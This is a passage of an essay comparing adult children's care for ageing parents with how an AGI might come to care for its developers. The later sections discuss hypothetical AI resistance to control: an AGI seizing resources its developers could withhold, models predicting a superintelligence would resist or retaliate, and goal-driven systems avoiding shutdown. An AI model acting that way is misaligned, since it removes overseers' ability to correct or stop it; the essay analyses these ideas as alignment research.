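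Suppose the rules require an adult to give her mother 60, and each child costs 20 to bear and raise. A woman with three children pays 60 to her mother and 60 for the children, and gets 180 from them when she is old. If she instead has no children, abandons her mother and banks the 120, a return of 40 per cent over the whole period would give her 168 in old age, so she does better by supporting her mother. At a return of 60 per cent she would have 192, and the bank would be the better choice. A woman with only one child pays 80 and gets back 60, so she loses money by following the rules, whatever return the bank offers.

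Cigno derives the general result that people are more likely to keep to the family constitution when incomes are high, and less likely when savings earn more or children cost more. The constitution is easier to sustain if old people want their children's company as well as money, because they cannot buy that company and can get it only by having kept the rules.

Cigno argues that a generation could not rewrite the rules in its own favour. A woman who wants to offer her children easier terms, without losing by it herself, has to take the money from what she owes her mother. That breaks the old rules, under which her children would then owe her nothing, so they would gain more from keeping those rules than from accepting hers. This argument holds only if no other workable set of rules would leave everyone better off.

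A woman who believes that her children will ignore the family constitution has no selfish reason to honour it herself. If enough people come to expect this of their children, the arrangement can collapse even though nobody's character has changed. Conscience and the neighbours' opinion help sustain the filial norms of Confucian societies, but they don't constrain Cigno's selfish adults.

The economists Donald Cox and Oded Stark proposed a different mechanism, which they called the demonstration effect. In their account, a couple looks after the wife's father partly because their own children are watching and may grow up to do the same for them. The children learn by example how to treat an old grandfather, without needing rules, punishment or calculation. Cox and Stark also argued that this gives older parents a reason to help a married son or daughter buy a home, since having grandchildren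 in the house makes that son or daughter more anxious to set a good example.

In Angelini's European data, grown children who had children of their own were in touch with their parents more often than those who had none. This fits the idea that people keep in touch with their parents to set an example for their own children, but Angelini suggests a simpler reason, that people with small children want help from the grandparents. People need less help with babysitting once their children can look after themselves, whereas setting a good example should still matter while teenagers are at home to see it, and matter much less after they leave. A study that followed the same families through those years could distinguish the two explanations.

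Neither mechanism gives childless people a reason to look after their parents, yet many do. Both also depend on the next generation one day having the same power over the caregiver. A grown child who expected never to grow old or need help could ignore the constitution and would gain nothing from the demonstration.

### What happened when parents lost their leverage

The anthropologist Yunxiang Yan lived as a young farmer in the 1970s in Xiajia, a village in the north-eastern Chinese province of Heilongjiang, and returned repeatedly from 1989 to study family life there. *Private Life under Socialism* (2003) describes how parents across the village lost control of nearly everything their grown sons had once needed from them.

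Before the Chinese revolution a father could own land, and a son who wanted to farm it had to stay on good terms with him. Collective farming ended that, and young people began to earn their own work points. When the collective broke up in the 1980s, officials divided the land per person, so sons got their shares from the village rather than from their fathers. Parents still paid for weddings, but young couples came to receive the bridewealth themselves and set up separate households sooner. Custom and the marriage market left many parents little choice but to hand over most of what they owned by the time they were fifty or sixty, before they needed care.

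Yan found that many old people in the village were living badly. Some got poor food, grudging support or open disrespect, and sons argued with their brothers over who should pay. Older villagers still believed that children owed their parents a debt they could never repay, but younger villagers had come to see support as one side of an exchange. A parent who had been unfair over a wedding or a house could therefore expect less.

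Yan does not think property was the only support for filial piety. The state had also attacked ancestor worship and the lineage organisations, and unfilial sons no longer faced the public disapproval they once had. These changes happened in one village within a few decades of each other, so nobody can tell how much of the decline in filial piety was due to property alone.

In 2016, after further visits, Yan reported that relations between old parents and married children in the village had grown closer. Both generations were now devoted to the grandchildren and put their money and effort into them. People spoke of being filial without being obedient, which resembles the survival of reciprocal filial piety in the national surveys. Parents had become useful and, in many families, loved, though they had not recovered their old authority.

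In a larger study, *No Free Lunch, Buddy*, Ciani and Deiana (2016) looked at 15,617 married couples in Italy. Nearly a third had received help with housing from their parents when they married, in the form of a house, free use of one, or money towards buying one. About 21 per cent of all the couples were looking after a parent or parent-in-law, and those who had received help were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be doing so than similar couples who had not. This suggests that children don't look after their parents only to secure an inheritance. If they did, couples who already had their share should do less.

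The difference was 5.7 points when parents let the couple live in a home the parents still owned, compared with 2.0 for other kinds of housing help. Couples who were getting money from their parents at the time of the survey, a small group, were 8.6 points more likely to be giving care. So the difference was largest when parents still had something to withhold, though it remained when they had given the property away.

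These comparisons cannot show why parents who give more receive more care. Parents may send money because a daughter is already caring for them. Couples who were given a house tended to live nearer, which explains some but not all of the extra care. Ciani and Deiana also suggest that a generous wedding gift may signal that more will follow, in which case the parents still had leverage.

Pensions make old people less needy, but the income stops when they die, so it leaves their children nothing to inherit. In South Africa, where the government greatly increased pensions for black citizens as apartheid ended, Robert Jensen (2004) estimated that each extra rand of pension reduced the money that children living elsewhere sent home by 25 to 30 cents, so parents kept most of the gain. The drop looks like the response of affectionate but hard-pressed children whose mother can now buy her own food.

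Chen, Eggleston and Sun (2018) studied the pension that China introduced for rural people in 2009 by comparing villagers just above and just below the qualifying age of 60 in two provinces. Pensioners were less likely to live with their grown children, especially sons, and exchanged less money and help with them, although the exchanges did not stop. The family bond may have weakened once the state took over some of the support that families had provided, or the pension may have let old people stop living with a daughter-in-law they disliked. We cannot tell from data on who lives where which of these happened, and probably both did.

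### Neglect and abuse

The World Health Organization defines elder abuse as an act, or a failure to act, that harms or distresses an older person within a relationship where trust is expected. Yongjie Yon and colleagues (2017) combined 52 studies from 28 countries and estimated that 15.7 per cent of people aged 60 and over living in the community had experienced it in the previous year. Psychological abuse was the most common form, at 11.6 per cent, followed by financial abuse at 6.8, neglect at 4.2, physical abuse at 2.6 and sexual abuse at 0.9. Estimates vary considerably with the questions asked and the country, and a large Canadian survey published in 2022 found a total of about 10 per cent. Surveys also tend to miss people with dementia, who cannot easily answer questions and are among those most at risk.

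Grown children commit only part of the abuse of older people. In the late 1980s the American sociologists Karl Pillemer and David Finkelhor interviewed 2,020 older people in and around Boston and found that 58 per cent of abusers were spouses and 24 per cent were children. They thought this was mainly because old people are at risk from whoever they live with, and more of them live with a spouse than with a child.

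Pillemer and Finkelhor found that the abusers in their survey were more likely to have mental, emotional or drinking problems, and often relied on the victim for money or a place to live. In an earlier study, Pillemer had compared 42 physically abused old people with 42 others, and found that about two-thirds of the abusers depended on their victims financially. The victims in the survey were not noticeably sicker or more dependent than people who had not been abused. These findings did not fit the common professional view at the time, which attributed abuse to the parent's weakness. Professionals pictured a daughter, worn out by a helpless parent, who one day lost her temper.

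The typical case is then something like a man of forty-five who has lost his job, drinks, and lives in his mother's flat on her pension. He is much stronger than she is, but he cannot easily leave. He might hit her to get money, or because he is ashamed of needing it. His strength makes the violence possible, but it does not explain why he is violent when an equally strong, better-off brother is not.

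Later research supports part of the older view. A 2016 review by Pillemer and others lists the victim's disability, poor health and cognitive impairment among the well-supported risk factors, alongside the abuser's mental illness, drug or alcohol use and dependence on the victim. Neglect in particular requires a victim who needs help. Claudia Cooper and colleagues (2009) asked 220 family carers of people with dementia in England how they behaved, and 52 per cent admitted to some abusive behaviour. Nearly all of it was verbal, such as shouting or swearing. Although these carers were often exhausted and had about as much power over another adult as anyone has in private life, only three reported physical abuse, which they said was occasional. Some others who hit would not have admitted it.

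Power alone explains abuse poorly. Almost every grown child of an eighty-year-old is the stronger of the two, yet most old people report no mistreatment. Greater strength removes one obstacle to abuse, but whether abuse follows depends on what the stronger person wants or needs from the weaker one, how much strain he is under, and what kind of person he is.

A son who is strong, rich and independent has little to gain by bullying his mother. If he doesn't care about her, he is more likely to move away and stop calling, and neglect statistics will include her only if someone expected him to look after her. Abuse surveys are therefore a poor guide to how often attachment lapses.

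The Boston findings also complicate the case of an AGI that still relies on its developers for chips and electricity. Its dependence would give it a reason to treat them well, but also a reason to take control of whatever they might withhold, much as the man in the spare bedroom has a reason to take charge of his mother's bank card. The comparison may fail if an AGI feels neither his shame nor his craving for drink, but dependence alone doesn't guarantee good treatment, even between people who once loved each other.

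## When protecting a parent becomes paternalism

Some adult children take decisions away from a parent because they are worried about her, and many of them see this as part of looking after her. They far outnumber those who abuse a parent for their own gain, such as a son who hits his mother to get her pension money.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions for this kind of act. Applied to a daughter and her father, they are:

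- She interferes with his liberty or autonomy.
- She does so without his consent.
- She does so only because she believes it will be good for him.

Lying counts as interference, even without force. By this definition, Zeng Yuan was being mildly paternalistic when he told his father that no food was left, because he was saving it for his father's next meal. A daughter who takes her father's car keys because he might run over a cyclist is protecting someone else, so her act isn't paternalistic by this definition, even if he resents it.

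Suppose an 84-year-old man gets out a ladder to clear his gutters a week after fainting in the kitchen. A soft paternalist thinks his daughter may stop him only long enough to find out whether he remembers fainting and understands the danger. If he does, and still wants to climb, she has to let him. A hard paternalist thinks she may sometimes take the ladder away even then. Dworkin illustrates the difference with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, whom others may stop if they cannot warn him. Dworkin defines soft paternalism for government action, but Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the idea in a form that also covers families. On this view, restricting what someone does can be justifiable only if he did not choose to do it in a substantially voluntary way.

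Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes with a person's means, from strong paternalism, which interferes with his ends. If the old man only wants a dry house, a weak paternalist could take the ladder and pay someone to clear the gutters, because climbing it is a bad way to get what he wants. But if he wants above all to go on looking after his own house, only a strong paternalist would overrule him. Families can easily confuse the two cases, because a daughter who thinks her father has misjudged a risk may not notice that he cares less about safety than she does.

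### From help to control

Children who override a parent have usually tried other things first. Toyokawa, Darling and Toyokawa (2021), in *Monitoring, Scaffolding, Intervening, and Overriding*, held group discussions with 16 adult children (average age 53) in the San Diego area. All of them began by saying that decisions about their parents' lives belonged to their parents. They usually watched and talked for a long time before they tried persuasion, took over part of a task or made the home safer. They overrode a parent only after something had gone wrong, or when someone in authority, such as a doctor or a minister, told them to act.

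One daughter, whose father had poor sight in his right eye, waited until he was in a good mood to ask whether he had thought of giving up driving. He said nobody else could take her mother to the doctor. She did not think his driving was impaired yet, so she dropped the subject but kept checking. Another daughter hid her father's key and sold his car after his doctor said he could no longer drive.

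Parents and children often disagree about how much risk the parent faces. Toyokawa and colleagues cite research in which children reported more problems and disabilities in their parents than the parents reported in themselves. Either side may be wrong. Parents may not notice their own decline or may want to make a good impression, while worried children look for signs of trouble and fear that other people will blame them if something happens.

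Once a parent becomes frail, the child may also be able to act without the parent's agreement. One woman's mother, whose sight was severely impaired, lived alone in Alabama in a house with a serious hygiene problem and refused to leave. After the mother's minister called the daughter to say that her mother could not go on living there, the daughter invited her to California for a visit and never let her return. If the mother had seen well, she could probably have gone home on her own. The daughter openly told the group that she had tricked her.

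Each intervention can make the next one easier. A father without a car needs lifts, so his daughter has some say in where he goes and whom he sees. One participant in San Diego started a spreadsheet of her mother's medicines after a car accident that she blamed on their side effects. A spreadsheet like this may well prevent another accident, but the daughter soon knows more about the medicines than her mother does, and a doctor may find it simpler to talk to the daughter.

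Parents who expect interference also have a reason to hide things. One mother sold her house to buy a larger one with her younger daughter and did not tell another daughter, who believed her mother had kept it from her to prevent her from interfering. The plan failed, and the mother ended up alone in a mobile home. A child who discovers such a secret will probably watch the parent more closely, which gives the parent more reason to hide things. Teenagers likewise hide information from parents whose authority they do not accept, according to research that Toyokawa and colleagues cite.

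The study is too small to show how many families go this far, and it includes only the children's accounts. It describes strategies that different people used and does not follow any family from one step to the next, so the idea that control builds on itself is an inference from the cases.

Some evidence suggests that most families do not have serious conflicts over protecting a parent. Horowitz, Silverstone and Reinhardt (1991) looked for conflicts over autonomy between frail older people and the relatives who cared for them, and found few significant ones. The relatives were more sensitive to questions of autonomy than the older people were. Both groups thought the disability itself was the main obstacle to independence, and for many people it must be, since a woman who cannot manage the stairs has lost a good deal of freedom before her son decides anything for her.

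### Cicirelli's studies of who decides

Cicirelli, who attributed protective behaviour to the fear of losing a parent, also studied how children make decisions for the parents they look after. In *Family caregiving*, Cicirelli (1992) treated people's existing beliefs about autonomy and paternalism as one influence on these decisions.

A later study, Cicirelli's (2003) *Mothers' and Daughters' Paternalism Beliefs and Caregiving Decision Making*, tested this by interviewing 50 mothers and their daughters separately. The mothers were 82.6 years old on average and the daughters 54.9. Each daughter gave at least ten hours of help a week, and all the mothers still had their mental faculties, so a soft paternalist would have had little reason to overrule them.

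Daughters made more paternalistic decisions when they or their mothers believed more strongly in paternalism. Some of these mothers may have been content to let a daughter decide, in which case Dworkin's condition about consent is hardly met. Daughters also made more such decisions when their mothers were more dependent, even though the mothers' minds were sound and needing help with shopping or housework is not the same as being unable to decide.

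Daughters reported conflict when their beliefs about paternalism differed from their mothers', but mothers' reports of conflict depended only on how paternalistic their daughters were. Satisfaction with the decisions was unrelated to either side's beliefs, so a mother who says she is satisfied may have a daughter who decides a great deal for her.

Asking a parent what she wants may not be enough to give her a real choice. In *Caregiving decision making by older mothers and adult children* (2006), Cicirelli gave an imaginary caregiving problem to 30 mothers with their sons and 29 mothers with their daughters and observed how they settled it. Some pairs were more systematic, but most considered few alternatives, agreed quickly and then found reasons for their choice. When a pair decides this way, whoever speaks first may have a large influence on the decision. The abstract does not report whether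 that was more often the mother or the child.

### Parents whom children call stubborn

A parent who resists help may seem stubborn to a child who thinks the help is sensible. Heid, Zarit and Fingerman (2016), in *My Parent is so Stubborn!*, asked 189 middle-aged people and their parents how often the parents insisted on their own way, resisted advice or persisted in what they were doing. More than 77 per cent of the children said this happened at least sometimes, and 66 per cent of the parents said the same about themselves. The children were about 55 on average and the parents about 80. They gave each other everyday support, according to Penn State's *Communication is key when dealing with aging parents*, and the children were not nursing helpless parents.

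Parents and children seemed to mean different things by stubbornness. In *My Parent is so Stubborn!*, children's reports depended on the parent's disability and their relationship with the parent, whereas parents' reports depended on their own personality. Parents who saw themselves as more neurotic or less agreeable reported more stubbornness. Some of what children call stubbornness may therefore reflect strain between them and their parents.

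The questions may have encouraged children to see it that way. SBS's *Think your aging parents are stubborn?*, a New York Times article from 2019, describes some of them, including one about whether parents ignored suggestions that would make their lives easier or safer. That wording assumes the suggestions were good.

A diary study gives lower figures. Heid, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship tensions and mood*, asked 192 middle-aged people to record their mood and the behaviour of 254 parents for seven days. Of these participants, 31 per cent reported insistent behaviour and 17 per cent reported risky behaviour. The two studies are hard to compare directly, because the first asked about behaviour in general over the past few months and the second about a single week.

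In *Adult Children's Responses to Parent "Stubbornness"* (2017), 383 middle-aged people most often said that they responded to a parent's resistance by "just letting their requests go". Those who did this more had more symptoms of depression and a less positive relationship with the parent. Reasoning with the parent was associated with a better relationship, and arguing with a worse one. These findings don't establish that children should give way less, because low mood may leave people without the energy to press a point, and it is easier to reason with a parent one already gets on with. Children who gave more support both reasoned and argued more, perhaps because helping a parent gives people opinions about how the parent should live.

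The SBS article also describes a family who settled a dispute over driving without anyone hiding the keys. Carl Abrams, a retired Air Force colonel in New Jersey, had knocked several mirrors off his car, fallen asleep at the wheel and sideswiped a truck. In 2016 his family told him to stop driving. He agreed to retake the state driving test and, to their surprise, "aced it". His wife then began refusing to ride with him. Over the following months he agreed to stop driving at night, then to drive only to familiar places, and finally to stay within five miles of home. He sometimes lost his temper, and his daughter found that it helped to wait and bring the subject up again later. By 2019, at 90, he was riding a scooter two miles to lunch twice a week. His family let him do this, although they disliked the six-lane road he had to cross.

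### Help that creates dependence

Even when a parent accepts help gladly, too much of it can leave her able to do less. The German psychologist Margret Baltes studied this in nursing homes in the United States and Germany from the late 1970s. Observers recorded what residents did, such as putting on a cardigan alone or waiting for someone to do it, and what the people around them did next. Staff usually helped at once when residents acted dependently, but usually did not respond when residents managed for themselves. Baltes called these patterns the dependency-support script and the independence-ignore script.

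A resident who buttons her own cardigan may therefore spend the morning alone, while a neighbour who waits for help gets five minutes of conversation with a nurse. Baltes thought that acting helpless was often an effective way to get company in a place where there was little of it, not simply a sign that residents had given up. Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl later found much the same pattern among old people living at home, so institutional routine is not the only cause. A daughter who stays for coffee only when there is cleaning to do may be teaching her mother to leave it undone.

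The order of behaviours in the observations does not prove that attention caused the dependence, because frail people both need more help and get more of it. But when Baltes and colleagues trained staff to encourage residents to do things for themselves, the residents became more independent, which is hard to explain by frailty alone. Baltes also accepted that some dependence is sensible. An old man may let his son do the laundry to save his strength for choir practice.

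A better-known experiment appears in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), in which the American psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggested that some of the frailty of people in institutions comes from having almost no decisions to make. According to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness, the administrator of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, called a meeting on each of two floors. She stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility for them on the second. The fourth-floor residents also had choices to make and a plant to look after, while nurses looked after the plants on the second floor.

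Three weeks later, average happiness had risen from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fallen from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The fourth-floor residents also improved more in alertness and active participation. Only 45 people, about half of those eligible, supplied these ratings.

The experiment became famous for a follow-up published in 1977. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. Rodin and Langer first gave a z-score of 3.14 for this difference, which would mean that chance alone would produce one so large about once in 600 times. A year later they corrected the figure to 1.73, or about once in 12, and called the result "only marginally significant". Hall's *Hotels and houseplants* concludes that choice had no effect on mortality, but the numbers are too small to show whether it did.

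Hall's objection to the design is more serious, and it affects the happiness results as well. The researchers chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a message to each floor instead of to individual residents, so a difference in the nurses, or anything else that happened on one floor that month, could have produced the same results. The psychologist James Coyne, quoted in McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, counts the study among the flashy but weakly controlled experiments of the 1970s. A later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, used a similar pair of messages with only 14 residents in each group. Baltes's work is better evidence that over-helping does harm, because it rests on many observations of what carers did and on a change in their behaviour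 that made a difference.

### Guardianship

An adult child has no legal right to hide a parent's car keys, but a court can give him one through guardianship. A judge decides that an adult cannot manage some or all of her affairs and gives another person, often a relative, the power to decide for her. The guardian may control where she lives, who treats her and how she spends her money. The names and details vary between countries and, in the United States, between states. Guardianship is the most complete reversal of power, because the parent's refusal no longer has any legal effect.

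Courts are supposed to make a decision for someone only when she lacks the capacity to make it herself. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up or communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a woman may be unable to judge an investment but able to say whom she wants to live with. People must also assume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and must not infer that she lacks it merely because her decision is unwise. This comes close to soft paternalism, and it would leave the man on the ladder free to climb as long as he knew what he was doing.

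In practice, guardians have often fallen short of the principle. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, collected hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians, covering 45 states and the District of Columbia over twenty years. In 20 cases it examined closely, guardians had stolen or improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people. The office chose the cases, so they do not show how common such abuse is, and no American agency kept a reliable count.

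One of the worst offenders was April Parks, a professional guardian in Nevada. In 2013 she arrived at the home of Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple near Las Vegas, with a court order they knew nothing about, and moved them into assisted living. Their daughter, who visited them often, had not known either. Parks later pleaded guilty to exploiting people in her care, and in 2019 a judge sentenced her to between 16 and 40 years in prison. In the Norths' case, the law took the decision away from both the parents and their child. Relatives can also misuse guardianship, and a son who is his mother's guardian and expects to inherit has an interest in how much she spends.

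A power of attorney is a milder arrangement in which someone who still has capacity chooses who may act for her. It was the only legal step anyone in the San Diego groups mentioned, and it came up when a parent had lost property or savings. The parent consents by signing, but one who signs because her daughter is cross with her may not feel she had much choice.

Supported decision-making goes further by leaving the decision with the person herself. She chooses people she trusts to explain options, go with her to appointments and help her tell others what she has decided. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires countries to give people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity, and in 2015 Texas became the first American state to recognise formal supported decision-making agreements. The American law professor Nina Kohn and colleagues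 warned in 2013 that there was little evidence about how well the approach worked, and that supporters might steer the person they were meant to help. The approach also began mainly with younger people who have intellectual disabilities, and someone with advanced dementia may no longer be able to hold any option in mind.

### Children who take charge too early

Some children take control of a parent when they are far too young to look after anyone. When a child takes on a parent's practical or emotional role, psychologists call it parentification. For example, Bowlby described families in which an anxious mother relied on her small child for comfort.

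In 1988 the American psychologists Mary Main and Jude Cassidy watched six-year-olds meet a parent again after about an hour apart. A few took charge of the reunion. Some ordered the parent around or humiliated her, while others were unnaturally cheerful and attentive, as if the parent needed comforting. Most of these children had, at a year old, behaved in confused and contradictory ways when the same parent came back into the room. Main and her colleague Erik Hesse proposed that such infants had a parent who was frightened or frightening, often because of her own loss or trauma, so the person they would run to for safety also alarmed them. By six, a child could make such a parent more predictable by taking charge of her.

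The bossy six-year-olds in Main and Cassidy's work have no real power over their parents, and their bossing and fussing both seem to be ways of calming themselves. A fifty-year-old son who phones his mother four times a day to check that she has eaten may be responding to her hunger, or he too may be trying to calm his own alarm. If it is alarm, her eating well will not be enough to stop him. However, Main and Cassidy's work does not show that bossy six-year-olds grow into controlling carers.

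### What separates protection from paternalism

One daughter in the San Diego groups had a mother who would not let her into the bathroom. The daughter shouted from outside that there was no need to be shy, and her mother shouted back that nobody was to come in. So the daughter put up handgrips, laid non-slip sheets and had the shower and toilet rebuilt. Her mother went on washing alone, as she wanted, with less chance of falling. The daughter was as worried as the woman who tricked her mother into leaving Alabama, and she also changed her mother's home, but her mother could still say no.

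Carl Abrams could also say no. He kept the car when his family told him to give it up, and after he passed the retest they had to go back to negotiating. The mother from Alabama may have been in more danger than either of them, and her minister thought so. But poor sight did not make her unable to understand the state of her house, and nothing her daughter reported suggests that anyone checked whether she could. If she did understand it and wanted to stay, her daughter was a hard paternalist.

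When a parent can no longer make decisions, her refusals are a less reliable guide, because she may refuse a bath out of fear or a doctor because she has forgotten that she is ill. A carer can still consider what she would have wanted and fit the help to that. But someone must have found out her wishes beforehand, and it takes something like filial maturity to see that they may differ from one's own. One woman in San Diego asked her mother where she wanted to spend her last days and what kind of care she would like, and her mother yelled that a daughter should not ask such things. The daughter never got another chance to raise it, so she will have to guess if her mother develops dementia.

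## How an AGI could acquire a filial bond

The daughters in San Diego had been attached to their mothers since infancy, about fifty years before they began looking after them. An AGI would have no such infancy, so its developers would have to supply something in its place. Several writers have proposed substitutes, but they disagree about what would create the bond and even about what kind of bond they want.

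### Teaching respect or forming an attachment

In *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, Nicolas Berggruen suggests instilling filial piety in AI. He repeats the Confucian point that feeding one's parents is not enough without respect, and wants that respect to extend beyond individual parents to all of humanity. Such an AI would still sometimes turn to its elders for guidance after it no longer needed them. Berggruen sees machines as our offspring because they grow out of human culture, including its prejudices and its generosity.

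Berggruen does not explain how anyone would instil filial piety in an AGI. Among people, pressure from relatives and neighbours helps enforce filial norms, but it would not work on an AGI unless somebody first made it care what others thought. Berggruen also describes filial piety in terms of hierarchy, continuity and esteem, which is close to the authoritarian kind that has weakened in China, Japan and Taiwan. An AGI would need its elders' permission even less than an educated daughter with her own salary does.

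In *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory* (2022), Jared Reser, who studies the brain, expects human intellect to look like an insect's to a superintelligent AI. He argues that the AI could still look out for us for the same reason that many people feel compelled to take care of their senile parents. To give it that feeling, he would raise it much as one raises a puppy. Early on it would still depend on its human companions, and he thinks this may be the only period in which it could form a secure attachment. During this time, people should give it attention and some freedom, protect it, correct it with brief time-outs and bear no grudges. They should also never let it think that they will discard it for a newer model, although AI companies regularly replace old models with new ones.

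Reser would also build in a counterpart to oxytocin, a hormone that helps mammals bond. A circuit would recognise events worth bonding over, such as a friendly conversation, and reward the AI for them. The circuit matters more than the puppy training, because secure attachment alone would make an AI seek people out but not look after them. But Reser's examples of the care that oxytocin prompts are a rat licking and nursing her pups and a woman singing to her baby. An AI with such a circuit might therefore treat people as its young rather than as its ageing parents, like the AI mother proposed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

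### Putting trust into the training text

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. *Supertrust* (Mazzu, 2024) compares pre-training to nature and post-training to nurture, and argues that trust between humans and a superintelligence has to come from pre-training.

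Mazzu argues that training text now contains a great deal about plans to keep AI under permanent control. He thinks a model trained on it will learn to distrust people, and that nobody could rely on later training to override that distrust in a system cleverer than its trainers. He would arrange pre-training as a curriculum that begins with evolution, survival and the family, then moves on to examples of trust between parents and children. It would present humanity as the mother of superintelligence and explain that people's controls are temporary, like the rules parents make for a small child, and the developers would have to be sincere about this.

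To illustrate the distrust, Mazzu asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 the same three questions 1,000 times per model. He asked for one-word answers about how humans will probably act towards a future superintelligence, how it would instinctively respond, and what it would then do. The models mostly answered that humans would try to control it. They described its instinctive response with words such as distrust, fear and resentment, and said it would then resist, dominate or retaliate.

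These answers are weak evidence about the models' own attitudes. Mazzu asked them to predict how an imaginary machine would react, and a novelist with no grievance might give the same answers. He accepts that his proposal does not depend on this illustration, but it does depend on the claim that trust within families is a natural strategy, found from elephants to primates, that produces children who instinctively protect their parents. He cites Hamilton in support, but Hamilton's rule favours care for an old parent only under narrow conditions.

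### Loosening control by degrees

For Mazzu, trust has to be there before people relax their controls. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, want the gradual relaxing of control to help create the trust. They call their approach autonomy-supporting parenting and give it four parts:

- Developers begin with strong guidance.
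- They hand over decisions step by step, starting in limited areas.
- They keep up the relationship through dialogue and negotiation.
- They aim for values that the AI holds as its own, beyond mere compliance.

In practice, developers would include the AI's preferences in the rewards they train it on, negotiate its guidelines with it, and discuss updates and shutdowns with it instead of just announcing them. Mossakowski and Grass predict that such systems would be more stable, cheat less, and show better judgment in situations their training and rules didn't cover. Developers could test this, which would be useful because a system that behaved well only under supervision would fail.

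Mossakowski and Grass have one practical case so far. Cade, a system of four software agents running on a Claude model, emailed them after they had posted an earlier version of their paper. At first Cade's operator had to approve everything it did outside its own workspace. Over about three months, they negotiated an arrangement in which Cade writes to people on its own and the operator watches the results. Mossakowski and Grass call this an initial proof of concept, and it shows that an operator can relax control in steps. Whether Cade has values of its own is less clear. It keeps a log of occasions when its trained compliance overrode its stated position, and it had recorded six of these and one occasion when it held to its position. The account comes mostly from Cade and its operator, and it contains no evidence about whether Cade would care what happened to the operator.

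In 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model, Claude, setting out the character and values it wants Claude to have. Mossakowski and Grass welcome that it treats Claude as having a personality and an identity, and as able to choose well where the rules give no answer, but they object that humans still set the ultimate goals and make the final decisions. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the present period of AI development. It also says it will aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and that what the company and Claude owe each other is unsettled. This is closer to Mazzu's temporary controls than to Berggruen's reverence, although Anthropic itself will judge when trust has increased.

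### Why a loving upbringing would not be enough

Puppies and human children are innately ready to respond to kindness. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, points out that many other things are not. A loving upbringing would not change a rock. People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees affectionately from birth, and some of them have lost limbs to the animals.

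Yudkowsky argued that a child who grows up kind because its parents were kind is showing a conditional response, which is to develop kindness if treated kindly. Natural selection built that response into humans, but a machine would have it only if someone built it in. Without it, a loving upbringing would not change a program that only maximises the number of paperclips. A designer who knew how to build the response could more easily make the machine kind regardless of its upbringing.

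The argument also applies to rebellion. Yudkowsky notes that a machine would have to be designed for resentment before it could resent its makers like a sullen teenager. That weakens Mazzu's warning that a superintelligence will feel threatened by its parents' controls, and Mossakowski and Grass's warning that an AGI may rebel because it has grown weary of them. All three can reply that almost any system with goals has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve much once it is off. That reason does not depend on resentment, so kindness would not remove it.

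Byrnes accepts that upbringing matters. Children in badly run orphanages suffer for it, and people raised in different cultures have different ideas of a good life. Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 that developers work out human social instincts, install them in an AGI, and then raise it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but doubts that it is practical. If an AGI could think a thousand times faster than a person, it could gain the equivalent of twenty years' experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with a human family would take up nearly all its training time, and a competitor who skipped them would finish first.

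*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) offers another way to combine upbringing with something like instinct. It assumes that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. A neural network learns care during its upbringing, and afterward its own reward can no longer change that care, however valuable its other goals become. The care is learned but functions like an instinct. This requires a network that can learn care, and making that care permanent would also make any mistakes in it permanent.

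### Byrnes's formula and two rewards

Byrnes sums up his own view in a formula, which he calls somewhat oversimplified:

appropriate innate social drives + appropriate life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

In people, innate drives come from circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A brain-like AGI would instead have a reward function, the code that determines which events count as good or bad for it, and programmers could write it however they liked. Byrnes calls an AGI with drives modelled on human ones a social-instinct AGI. Its designers would base their confidence in it on understanding how drives and experience together produce goals, since they would not specify its goals directly.

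Byrnes thinks two drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, matter most. Suppose a girl brings her grandmother a cup of tea. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure she gets from thinking that her grandmother is enjoying it, and the same drive makes it unpleasant to think of her grandmother in pain. Approval Reward works the same way for her grandmother's feelings about her, so it pleases her that her grandmother thinks well of her. In time she can get some of that pleasure when nobody is watching, from seeing herself as someone who looks after her grandmother. Byrnes traces pride, self-image and much norm-following to Approval Reward.

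Each drive also has a reversed form, and these make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and look for fights. Byrnes would leave the reversed forms out. He would keep both of the kinder drives, because he expects Sympathy Reward alone to lead a powerful AGI to maximise pleasant feelings regardless of what people wanted for themselves.

Sympathy Reward is closer to the caregiving system, and Approval Reward is closer to whatever makes a man ashamed to stop bringing his father groceries. Neither drive is attachment, since an AGI with both would have no urge to run to its developers when something alarmed it. But they are arguably more useful than attachment in a child who has become stronger than its parents.

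In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes sketches how programmers might give an AGI such drives. The AGI would first need concepts of human emotions that its programmers could locate and label. It could get these concepts by having emotions of its own and recognising them in others, or by watching many videos of people and learning to predict their behaviour, after which the programmers would have to find the concepts inside it. Byrnes leans towards the second method but sees problems with it, and he notes that nobody has a complete model of human emotions and moods to work from.

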